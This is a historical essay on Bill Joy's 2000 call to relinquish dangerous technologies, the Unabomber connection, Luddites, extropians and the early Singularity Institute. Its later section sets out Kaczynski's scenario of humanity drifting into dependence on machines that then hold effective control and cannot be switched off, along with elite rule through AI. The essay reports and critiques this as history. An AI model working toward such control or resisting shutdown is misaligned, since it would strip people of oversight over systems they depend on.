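# Bill Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies, and the fear of being taken for a Luddite or a violent radical

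## The people and movements involved in 2000

In April 2000 the American technology magazine Wired published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included artificial intelligence, would soon give individuals and small groups destructive power that only states had held before. He proposed that people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He also wrote that he saw some merit in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who was then in prison for killing three people with homemade bombs.

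Joy's essay matters to the history of AI safety because transhumanists, among whom much of the early thinking about the dangers of AI took shape, rejected its proposal. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Some of them called relinquishment Luddite, after the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Organised public campaigns to pause AI began in earnest only in 2023. People who worried about AI may have kept quiet for so long because they were afraid of looking like Luddites or like Kaczynski, or they may simply have thought Joy was wrong or wanted to build the machines themselves. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of who the parties were and what they wanted at the time.

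### Bill Joy

As a graduate student at Berkeley in the mid-1970s, Joy wrote software for small computers, including the text editor vi, and sent it to other users. It grew into the Berkeley version of Unix, an operating system, and so many people wanted it that he never finished his doctorate. In 1982 he joined the founders of Sun, where he helped design microprocessors and worked on the programming language Java. He had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, as the supercomputing director Karin (2000) reminded readers.

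Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that humans were going to become robots or fuse with them. A year later, Joy (2000) gave a first, short version of the argument in a talk that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed. The Wired essay reached the news-stands on 13 March 2000, and Markoff (2000) covered it in the New York Times the same day. Markoff wrote that such warnings were old but had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, while almost everyone in the computer industry expected technology to do more good than harm. Danny Hillis, a builder of supercomputers and a friend of Joy's, told Markoff that Joy was "pretty unusual". This first news story also included a reply about the motives of people who gave such warnings. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology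 officer, said that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, probably because change frightened them.

The essay appeared near the peak of the dot-com boom, which added to its effect. Reuters called it a "rare cry of caution" in an industry that depended on rapid, unplanned advances. Executives at a conference in Arizona gave Reuters mixed opinions. Steve Kirsch, the founder of the search company Infoseek, thought that research into embryonic stem cells was moving too slowly and that the delay would cost lives. Steve Larsen of the software firm Net Perceptions agreed with Joy that technologists neglect the long-range implications of their work. Joy had not turned against his industry. A week earlier he had published a generally optimistic cover article in Fortune, and he told Markoff that the Fortune article dealt with the short term and the essay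 with the long term.

Even people who found nothing new in the essay thought it mattered because Joy had written it. In *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, a post to the nettime mailing list, cisler (2000) recommended it for the writer's credentials and added that others had said the same before. The critic Postrel, in *Joy, to the World*, thought the essay childish but still ranked Joy as "a techno-celebrity of the first order". Wired's letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), repeated a line from the Times of London that people were comparing the article to Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, though the magazine had an obvious interest in doing so. Friends and critics agreed on Joy's standing, which made it awkward to accuse him of hating machines.

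### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski was a mathematician who taught at Berkeley from 1967 to 1969, resigned without explanation, and from 1971 lived in a cabin without electricity or running water near Lincoln, Montana. From 1978 to 1995, he posted or planted sixteen bombs. They killed three people and wounded 23 by the usual count, or 24 according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008).

Kaczynski's early targets were universities and airlines, hence the FBI's code name UNABOM, but his victims repeatedly included people who worked with computers. In 1982 a package meant for Patrick Fischer, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, injured his secretary when she opened it. In 1985 a bomb outside a computer store in Sacramento killed the owner, Hugh Scrutton. In 1993 another bomb badly injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale and a friend of Joy's, who lost the sight of one eye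 and part of his right hand. Two bombs went off at Berkeley, where Joy had made his name. Joy wrote that he, like many colleagues, had felt he could easily be next. The fear was realistic, since by the FBI's account Kaczynski picked his victims at random from library research.

In June 1995 Kaczynski sent a 35,000-word essay to the New York Times and the Washington Post and threatened to kill again unless one of them printed it. The Attorney General and the director of the FBI advised publication, hoping a reader would recognise the author. The Post published the essay on 19 September, and Kaczynski's brother David recognised the writing. Agents arrested Kaczynski on 3 April 1996, and he pleaded guilty in January 1998.

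Kaczynski wrote *Industrial Society and Its Future* as "we" and signed it FC (1995). He opened by claiming that the Industrial Revolution and its consequences had been "a disaster for the human race". He conceded that industry had lengthened lives in rich countries, but he thought it had also made life unfulfilling and taken away people's dignity and autonomy, and that no reform could prevent this. He argued that the system's collapse would be painful, but that it should come soon because it would be worse if the system grew larger. He therefore called for a revolution, which might or might not use violence, against "the economic and technological basis of the present society".

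Anti-technology radicalism, the view that the whole technological system must come down, also has adherents who reject violence. Kaczynski wrote its most famous text and did the most to discredit it. Joy was far from holding this view. He thought the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably, and he took from Kaczynski only a single passage, on human dependence on intelligent machines, which he had found in a book by Kurzweil.

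### Luddites and neo-Luddites

The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the years after 1811. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) describes them as displaced workers defending a traditional crafts economy against mechanised production. They were mostly protecting their livelihoods and had no general theory of technology. English authorities crushed the rebellion after fifteen months, as Chepesiuk recounts in an interview with Kirkpatrick Sale, the historian of the movement, although scattered Luddite activity continued until about 1816. By the late twentieth century, "Luddite" was mostly an insult for anyone who objected to a new machine.

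In the 1990s a few Americans deliberately took up the name Luddite. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in March 1990. According to Crow's Nest Distribution's *The Neo-Luddites*, the manifesto was meant to legitimize people who were troubled by modern technology and resisted it. Glendinning went much further than Joy later did, wanting to dismantle nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies as well as genetic engineering. Joy was also worried about genetics, but in that field he mainly feared an engineered plague, and he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care.

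Sale, a journalist and co-founder of the New York Green Party, gave the neo-Luddites a history with *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), his book on the original Luddites. The movement was loose, and Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* included in it both essayists who were uneasy about computers, such as Sven Birkerts and Clifford Stoll, and people who had lost jobs to automation or seen industrial waste poison their backyards. Some of them met in April 1996 in a Quaker meeting hall in Barnesville, Ohio, for what they called the Second Luddite Congress. Its manifesto, which the encyclopaedia article *Neo-Luddism* quotes, described "a leaderless movement of passive resistance".

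The congress had reason to insist on passivity. It opened ten days after Kaczynski's arrest, and Sale, who played a large part in drafting its manifesto, had earlier judged the Unabomber to be a rational man with reasonable beliefs about technology. The name "Luddite" also had older associations with violence. *Questioning Progress*, a Christianity Today essay on the congress, found it hard to separate the name from lynching and midnight havoc, and recalled that Kevin Kelly of Wired had opened an interview with Sale by asking what the Luddites had ever achieved besides arson and vandalism. By the time Joy wrote, "Luddite" could suggest a quiet person at a Quaker meeting, a machine-breaker or a murderer, and people who used the word did not have to specify which they meant.

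### The extropians and the Foresight Institute

The extropians, the most active transhumanist group of the 1990s, stood at the other pole. Max More, a philosopher who had studied at Oxford, started the magazine *Extropy* with a friend in 1988, in an edition of 50 copies. According to the AI researcher Goertzel (2000) in *The Extropian Creed*, an e-mail list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved online in 1997. More's organisation, the Extropy Institute, ran the list. The word "extropy" was coined as the imagined opposite of entropy and stood for endless progress and self-transformation through technology.

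Goertzel, who had worked with one extropian and corresponded with others, thought the group's politics set it apart. Nearly all of them were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or most of government, and More believed that governments were holding back research in crucial fields. Joy's proposals to limit research and to enforce the limits by inspection were both bound to offend them.

Some in the movement also took the end of humanity calmly. Goertzel quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero to the extropians, who said in 1993 that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel concedes that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and notes that More imagined a benevolent superman. Goertzel's essay is a polemic in places, and he wrote it shortly after his extropian friend's suicide, so its account of the movement's psychology cannot be taken as neutral.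 The facts about the movement's politics come largely from the extropians' own published principles.

The mailing list included people who later became prominent in the field of AI risk. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) names among its prominent members Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known voices on the dangers of AI; the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*; the economist Robin Hanson; and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler. After reading the archive, Tabarrok was surprised at how much of today's debate on AI and human extinction the list's members had already had by 1996.

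These membership lists come from later admirers, but surviving messages support them. In a September 1998 message to the list, Finney (1998) discussed a dispute between Hanson, More and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge over how fast the "Singularity" would come. Vinge had also replied to Bostrom in that dispute. The Singularity was Vinge's term for the point when technology produces minds smarter than human ones and the future becomes unpredictable. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, had expected the means to create such minds within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Yudkowsky felt at home in this group. On learning that nobody had archived the list's early years, Yudkowsky (1999) lamented the lost words of "some of the most intelligent people on the planet".

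The Foresight Institute was close to the transhumanist movement but more respectable. Drexler founded it in the late 1980s, after his book *Engines of Creation* had introduced many readers, including Joy, to nanotechnology. Its stated purpose was to prepare society for advanced technologies, and Drexler had written at length about their dangers, including self-copying machines that might consume all life on Earth. Joy spoke at Foresight's first conference on nanotechnology, in October 1989, and told the audience that scientists could not simply do their science and ignore the ethical issues. Yudkowsky later became a Senior Associate there. Joy had read the transhumanists' books and spoken at their conference, so they could not easily dismiss his alarm as ignorance.

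### The Singularity Institute

On 27 July 2000, four months after Joy's essay, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would do more than any other organisation to make AI risk a subject of its own, but it began with a different aim.

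The Singularity Institute set out to build a smarter-than-human intelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described the technologies and efforts needed to get there from the world of 2000. The method was a "seed AI", a program of moderate ability that can rewrite its own code, becomes better at rewriting it as it improves, and continues until it can "decide what to do next". In May 2000, while readers were still arguing about Joy, Yudkowsky rushed out a technical paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in time for a Foresight gathering. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky's announcement to Foresight's readers of the institute's charitable status, gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first such machine.

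In the same announcement, the institute listed "Friendly AI", meaning the design of goals that would make a machine benevolent, among its subjects, and said it had begun to press the idea on other AI projects. On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, it described its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Its founders therefore saw that such a machine might be built badly, and they wanted to build it well and, if possible, first. Yudkowsky cannot have been hiding a wish to halt AI in 2000 for fear of being taken for a Luddite, because he was raising money to create it.

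In April 2004 the Singularity Institute still described itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in a passage that Nova (2004) quotes in *The Singularity Institute*. The encyclopaedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's shift towards identifying and managing the risks of AI to 2005, five years after Joy's call for relinquishment.

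## What Joy meant by relinquishment

When Joy first set out his argument, to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, he asked only for a discussion of what people want to become. Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, thought that people might well create artificial intelligences exceeding their own within the next century, and complained that science was providing "possibilities but no useful limits". By the time Wired printed the longer version, he had moved the date for intelligent robots up to 2030 and wanted some research to stop.

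### The argument

The Wired essay is as much a memoir as an argument, with digressions on Star Trek, Joy's grandmother and the physicists of Los Alamos, and Joy never lists his premises. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, in Joy's abbreviation) can all produce things that copy themselves, so a single release can do harm far beyond its original scale.
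2. They require knowledge, and no rare materials or large plants. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause mass destruction.
3. Companies are developing them for profit and in competition with one another, and nobody makes money by publicising the dangers.
4. The dangerous capabilities are likely to arrive within about thirty years, and people may be unable to undo a mistake.
5. Humanity cannot escape the danger by leaving Earth.
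6. Defensive shields would come too late, and building them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.
7. The only realistic course left is to limit the development of the technologies that are too dangerous, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's argument depends mostly on self-replication. He knew the problem from computer networks, where messages can multiply out of control, but the worst result there is a disabled machine or network. Engineered organisms and tiny machines would do physical damage. He took his most lurid example from Drexler, who had described artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario that nanotechnologists call "gray goo". In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, a conversation with Walker that year, he used the more familiar example of influenza, which one person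 passes on with a sneeze and which then replicates without anyone's help.

Nuclear weapons had needed scarce materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually needed large programmes. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview published a few weeks after the essay, he listed seven differences from nuclear technology, all of which made regulation harder: the pace of progress, the amplifying effect of copying, the impossibility of calling back something deadly, commercial ownership, cheap tools, the blurred line between machines and life, and the difficulty of making specific predictions. He could just about imagine managing many companies with disastrous technologies in their laboratories, but not every person in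 the world.

Joy based his dates on progress in hardware. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, to run out around 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from individual molecules had become practical, and Joy extended the trend for another thirty years. He concluded that computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030, which he thought was enough to make an intelligent robot possible, and he saw only a small step from there to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. He expected "assemblers", machines that would build things atom by atom, within twenty years. He did not explain how computing power would turn into intelligence, and relied on Kurzweil and Moravec on this point. He admitted that in all his years of designing software and microprocessors he had never felt he was designing an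 intelligent machine.

Joy also borrowed his estimates of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and substantially higher for anyone who accepts the "doomsday argument" that we should be reluctant to believe we are among the very earliest humans who will ever live. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy pointed out that neither figure covered the many horrible outcomes short of extinction, but he gave no time period for either and did not say how much of Leslie's 30 percent came from GNR. The numbers also support his case less than they seem to, because a far smaller chance of extinction would justify great caution, and even a very large one would not prove that giving up research is the way to reduce it.

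Joy reported that some serious people already wanted humanity to colonise the galaxy as fast as possible, with probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. If Kurzweil and Moravec were right, he wrote, the move might be necessary by the middle of this century. He asked who would accept responsibility for those left behind, most of us, and suspected that the emigrants would take their problems with them.

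Joy did not think defences would work either. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He compared such schemes to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had judged that local defences were feasible if some missiles could be let through, but that a national shield was nonsense. For robotics and genetic engineering, the essay does little more than assert that shields would fail. Joy gave Walker a better reason when he said that a defender must stop every virus, including unknown ones, while an attacker needs only one to get through.

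Joy argued for relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, so his argument depended on considering all the plausible ones, and he considered only a few. He mentioned liability and regulation only in a footnote, citing David Forrest's analysis of whether developers of nanotechnology could be made to pay for any harm they caused. No developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should do the work at all. Joy inferred that only government regulation was left, called this "not a comforting thought", and went no further. His critics soon proposed other alternatives.

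### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's example of people deliberately giving up a powerful technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he called "a shining example of relinquishment". President Nixon renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons on 25 November 1969. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the offensive programme had just come to fruition after 25 years. Nixon's government extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stock, though it continued to research defences. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

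Joy explained that the United States gave up biological weapons because they took enormous effort to create but were easy for others to duplicate, and might end up with rogue states or terrorists. The country would therefore be safer if it never created them. That reasoning applies well to GNR, as does the American example of acting alone, without preconditions, and giving up something that worked.

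Other features of the Nixon case fit Joy's proposal poorly. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a complex that belonged to the Army Chemical Corps, with a laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a production plant in Arkansas. A president could close all of it with one decision, but no one person could shut down GNR. Joy conceded that the GNR technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", and he found it hard to imagine confining them to national laboratories. Nixon also gave up only the weapons, and American biologists went on studying dangerous microbes, which is necessary for making vaccines. The precedent supports abandoning a particular use of knowledge, whereas Joy wanted people to forgo some of the knowledge itself.

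The Soviet Union also joined the 1972 convention but kept making biological weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts President Yeltsin's admission, after the Cold War, that the Soviets had kept up a formidable offensive programme throughout, as American officials had long known. In 1979 more than 60 people died of inhaled anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. According to Harvard Magazine's *Battling Bioterrorism* (2002), a nearby military research facility was only rumoured to be the source until the 1990s, when Jeanne Guillemin and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson documented the outbreak. Joy cites a talk by Meselson in his footnote on the weapons conventions but never mentions Sverdlovsk or the Soviet programme.

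The precedent still has some force despite the omission. If the United States was safer for not inventing new germ weapons that others could copy, that was true whether or not the Soviet Union cheated. But Joy wanted relinquishment to prevent any release anywhere, and a single cheat would defeat that aim. The Soviet programme was run by a state, with laboratories and a large staff, and knowing about it was not enough to end it. The groups Joy feared most would be much smaller and harder to find.

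### Inspectors, companies and an oath

Joy called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and when Joy wrote, negotiators were still working on a protocol to strengthen compliance. In November 2001 John Bolton, who led the American delegation at a review conference in Geneva, said the protocol was "dead" and "not going to be resurrected", according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. Bolton accused Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea of violating the convention, and the United States offered nine voluntary measures in place of the protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention does provide for inspections, and Joy would have done better to build on that.

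Joy saw that the main difficulty would be verification. Inspectors can enforce a prohibition only if they can tell forbidden work from permitted work, and he thought verification would become harder in direct proportion to how alike the two looked. Nuclear tests had been relatively easy to monitor because they released measurable radioactivity, but a laboratory that alters a virus to make a vaccine may look very much like one that alters it to make a weapon. Inspectors would therefore need to see what companies were doing in their computer systems as well as on their premises. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom, and suggested that companies might accept inspection in return for new protections for their intellectual property.

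In the Salon interview he tried out one such protection, an unpublished patent, which would let a company study a dangerous virus and own the results without revealing how the virus worked. He began to doubt the idea almost at once, because he could not see how anyone would enforce a secret patent and it reminded him of Kafka. Someone would also have to decide who could see the secrets. Castillo reports in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* that Joy, speaking at Harvard in May 2000, stopped short of proposing a body to oversee technology and ideas. But he told the audience that the law would have to distinguish speech from weapons more precisely once computer code could be a weapon, and that "we may have to amend the Constitution".

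Inspection would also depend on the people inside the laboratories. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary, "even at high personal cost". He saw this as a response to a call by the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the atomic bomb, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. After Joy repeated the idea at a conference in Camden, Maine, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* reported that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already proposed such an oath for scientists, engineers and executives.

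John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid thought Joy was right to raise the alarm, but in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) they found the refusal of individual scientists weak compared with the threat he described. On Joy's own premises it is hard to disagree, because an oath restrains people who have a conscience and a profession to lose, and he feared people with neither. An oath makes more sense as a support for inspection, since a frightened technician may notice what an inspector would miss.

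### What people were supposed to give up

Joy never listed the research he wanted stopped. He wrote that if humanity could agree on what it wanted, "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish", so the list would have to come out of the discussion he hoped to start. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, a preview of a lecture Joy gave in Princeton that October, remarked that Joy offered few practical measures beyond relinquishment. Joy later told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he had left out a set of solutions because it would have made the article less striking. He said he had published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post soon afterwards, but that it had received too little attention.

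Joy's remarks in 2000 and 2001 give some idea of what he meant by relinquishment. In nanotechnology he most feared assemblers that copy themselves, but he refused to work in the field at all. *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (Jackson, 2000) reported that he said "I won't work on nanotechnology" in a talk at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation. The Pentagon's research agency had co-sponsored the talk, and President Clinton was asking for $274 million for nanotechnology research in the coming year.

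In genetics, the essay has a fairly narrow target, the ability to engineer a plague. By February 2001 Joy was willing to go further. At a forum in Grace Cathedral, San Francisco, he suggested that perhaps science should stop manipulating genes if the consequences for society would be dire, even if a gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. *Guiding Science* (Scheinin, 2001), a newspaper report that a reader reposted to the extropians' mailing list, adds that people had walked out on Joy before over this idea. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, asked whether families should really lose the benefits of the human genome because of a "speculative theory" that someone would misuse it.

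Joy was least specific about robotics, the part of GNR that includes AI. His essay doesn't identify any kind of AI research that people should stop, so someone who worried mainly about AI in 2000 could have accepted all of his premises and still not known what to oppose. Joy thought faster computers would make intelligent robots possible. Sun made computers, but Joy told Salon that he had little control over the speed of personal computers. Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, challenged him on this at the cathedral: "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory."

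He was also inconsistent about whom to restrain. He told Salon that he worried about "crazy people", not commercial companies, but he told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous outcome. Keeping dangerous information from the public might stop a lone maniac, but it would not stop a careless company, because the company already has it.

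Though vague, relinquishment differs from several similar proposals. Joy wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", not whole fields, and of telling them apart from legitimate work, so he expected that work to continue. His 2001 remark about gene research went beyond what he had written. Nor did he propose a temporary pause, since he set no end date and did not believe that technical safeguards would be ready in time. He wrote that some knowledge "is too dangerous and is best forgone". Ordinary regulation generally governs what people may do with knowledge they already have, such as which drugs they may sell. Joy wanted to intervene earlier, when a scientist decides whether to find something out.

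### What Joy did next

For some months Joy campaigned hard, mainly by speaking. Karin noted that he raised the subject at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN, and by October 2000 Dixon counted at least one talk or article a week. About 1,000 people came to a debate at Stanford, where Salon reported that the crowd was receptive but his fellow scientists were unconvinced. Joy sent the essay to a few hundred senior people at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive. He had modest hopes from the start. Before the essay appeared, he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development, and in April he told Salon that "we're a very long way from any prospect of any action".

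His remedies gradually changed. At Grace Cathedral he suggested that companies put a price on risk in their accounts, and that the law limit speech that spreads dangerous technical knowledge. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT* summarises a later magazine interview in which he wanted businesses doing risky research to buy insurance against catastrophe, and guilds of scientists to restrict access to dangerous ideas. In *Joy After Sun*, by Joy and Schlender (2003), he argued that it was much better to make harmful things cost more than to forbid them. This is hard to reconcile with his old footnote, because an insurer could not pay for the destruction of the biosphere any more than a developer could. He came closer to an answer in *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), where he said that the most expensive products would be withdrawn, so high enough premiums would have the same effect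 as a ban.

Joy wrote two manuscripts for a book based on the essay. The first was a warning, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made redundant. He held back the second, which offered prescriptions, because they did not satisfy him. "You don't get two shots at something like this," he told Reiss. He had also grown tired of the subject. In the Fortune interview, given just after he resigned from Sun in 2003, he called the essay his "public service or public penance" and said that talking about such things all the time was "a very negative energy". When Reiss asked whether the criticism had affected him, he answered "Not really", though he wished that people reading the essay online could tell his words from the Unabomber's. By his own account, he stopped because he was weary and lacked good answers, not because he feared being called a Luddite.

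He went into venture capital. In 2006 his firm announced $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation, to pay for antiviral drugs, faster diagnosis and new vaccines. He had thought defences of this general kind inadequate in 2000, and he still believed they would fail if scientists kept publishing the gene sequences of pathogens. The firm had also dedicated $100 million to new materials, and Joy spoke warmly of carbon nanotubes, six years after he had sworn off nanotechnology. Nanotubes do not copy themselves, so his original argument did not apply to them. He told Huang that he did not expect humanity to become extinct this century, although "we could make a pretty big mess".

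There is no sign that Joy ever tried to build a public movement. When Walker asked whether he saw a political movement capable of constraining technology, he replied, "That would be very rational," then talked about scientists' dislike of constraints and the lack of suitable institutions. His model was the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had met since 1957 to discuss arms control, and in 2003 he still wanted scientific communities to police themselves. When asked what would make them accept this, he answered, "Catastrophe." Others used his name. An advertisement against technological optimism, which the Foresight Institute discussed, cited his "grave doubts" about nanotechnology and called him one of the few major scientists to criticise it openly.

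A public campaign against a new technology was possible at the time. Brown and Duguid describe how protesters, courts and wary consumers in Europe, India and the United States had put the makers of genetically modified crops on the defensive within a few years. Those campaigners opposed specific seeds and companies, whereas Joy had given his readers no comparable target.

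## The Kaczynski passage and what agreeing with it commits one to

In the hotel bar in 1998, Kurzweil also gave Joy part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which promised near-immortality to people who merged with their machines. Joy was most troubled by a dark passage of about 500 words that Kurzweil had quoted from another writer. Readers learned only after turning the page that the writer was Kaczynski.

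The passage is paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto that Kaczynski signed FC, where the heading is "The Future". Kurzweil's book, and then Wired, printed it under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", so Joy's readers saw the word "Luddite" before the argument itself. The quotation includes Kaczynski's forecast but leaves out his conclusion, five paragraphs later, that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences".

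Kurzweil's book quotes the passage and names its author only after a page break. Joy would hand the book to friends, let them read the passage, and watch their reaction as they found out who had written it. He does not report how they reacted, but they had to judge the reasoning before they knew it was Kaczynski's. He did the same with Wired's readers, printing the passage without a name and identifying the author straight afterwards. This was a fair way to get the argument a hearing, but it also made Kaczynski's name what people were most likely to remember.

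### Drift, or rule by an elite

In the future Kaczynski dislikes, the technology works. He assumes in the passage that computer scientists will build machines that do everything better than people can, and in the paragraph before it that industrial society survives and gets rid of its faults.

If people let such machines make their own decisions, Kaczynski argues, nobody can guess what the machines will do. He expects people to drift into dependence on them, rather than deliberately hand over power or have it seized. People will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines get better results. Meanwhile, society will grow more complicated, until people are no longer able to make the decisions that keep it running. "At that stage the machines will be in effective control," he writes. People could not simply turn the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily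 that doing so "would amount to suicide".

Alternatively, people might keep control of the machines. Ordinary people would then control their own cars and personal computers, while a tiny elite ran the large systems. Kaczynski thinks an elite already runs them, but he expects that intelligent machines will give it better means of controlling everyone else and that it will no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might kill the superfluous masses, while a humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after everyone, provide wholesome hobbies and send the dissatisfied for "treatment". Kaczynski allows that people might be happy under such care, but he thinks they would not be free and would have the status of domestic animals.

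Kaczynski argues more carefully about drift than about the elite. People could drift into dependence on machines without anyone intending it and without a single moment of surrender, because each step makes sense to the person who takes it. But if nobody can guess how the machines would behave, they might behave well, so he has argued only that people would be unable to change their minds. He asserts without argument that a few people will keep control, and he doesn't mention elections or courts that might prevent it. His point about labour is serious, because rulers who need nobody's work have less reason to treat people well.

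Others had made similar predictions. In his introduction to Kaczynski's collected writings, *Technological Slavery* (2010), the philosopher David Skrbina quotes the English writer Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day. Joy found contemporary support in Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec compared humans to South America's marsupials, which northern mammals almost wiped out within a few thousand years after North and South America joined. He thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could afford, although governments could tax the robots and perhaps support people for a long time. Joy called Moravec's material "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument", although Moravec had founded a large robotics research programme and did not want to stop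 the robots.

Joy also flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis about the passages over dinner. Hillis told him that the changes in Kurzweil's scenario, in which humans merge with robots, would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was at peace with this scenario. Kaczynski had also predicted gradual change that people would accept, but he saw this as the danger.

### What Joy conceded

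Kaczynski had injured Joy's friend Gelernter. Joy wrote that he was no apologist for Kaczynski, and that Kaczynski's actions were murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. He added, "He is clearly a Luddite, but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument." Joy found it difficult to acknowledge, but he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt compelled to confront it.

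Joy treated the passage as a case of unintended consequences, and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics, which had bred resistant bacteria, and of DDT, which had bred resistant mosquitoes. The comparison fits Kaczynski's account of people drifting into dependence on machines. It hardly fits the half of the passage about an elite, who would know what they were doing, and Joy did not discuss that half. His case for relinquishment would be much the same without the passage, which contains nothing about machines that copy themselves, engineered plagues or terrorists.

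Kaczynski matters more to the essay as an example of the danger, the obvious real case of the "extreme individuals" Joy feared. Thinking about him and the roboticists reminded Joy of *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague in revenge. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. He wanted to keep dangerous knowledge away from people like Kaczynski, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he admired him.

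In a footnote, Joy agreed with Gelernter, who had called printing the manifesto a tough decision for the newspapers. Gelernter thought publishing might end the killing or expose the author, but it also meant giving in to terrorism, and the bomber might be lying about stopping. He would have advised the papers not to publish, and was glad nobody had asked him.

Five years later Joy reprinted three paragraphs of the same text in a national magazine. This was consistent, because the objection in 1995 was to rewarding a threat, and by 2000 Kaczynski was in prison and had nothing to bargain with. A weaker objection remains, that Kaczynski had used his bombs to get attention for his ideas and Joy was giving him more of it. That is a reason to hesitate before quoting him, but it doesn't affect whether his forecast is right.

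### Where Joy and Kaczynski part

A suspicious reader could find more agreement between the two men than Joy admitted. FC wrote that enthusiasts for technology were taking everyone on "an utterly reckless ride into the unknown", and Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Both thought people could still change course. Kaczynski asked his readers to speculate about what Iraq or North Korea would do with genetic engineering, and Joy also worried about rogue nations.

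Kaczynski wanted to break the power of large organisations so that individuals and small groups would have more. Joy, however, was afraid of what individuals and small groups would do with the power they were about to get. Kaczynski complained that people already needed "a license for everything", and he would have seen Joy's inspection regime as one more large organisation supervising everyone.

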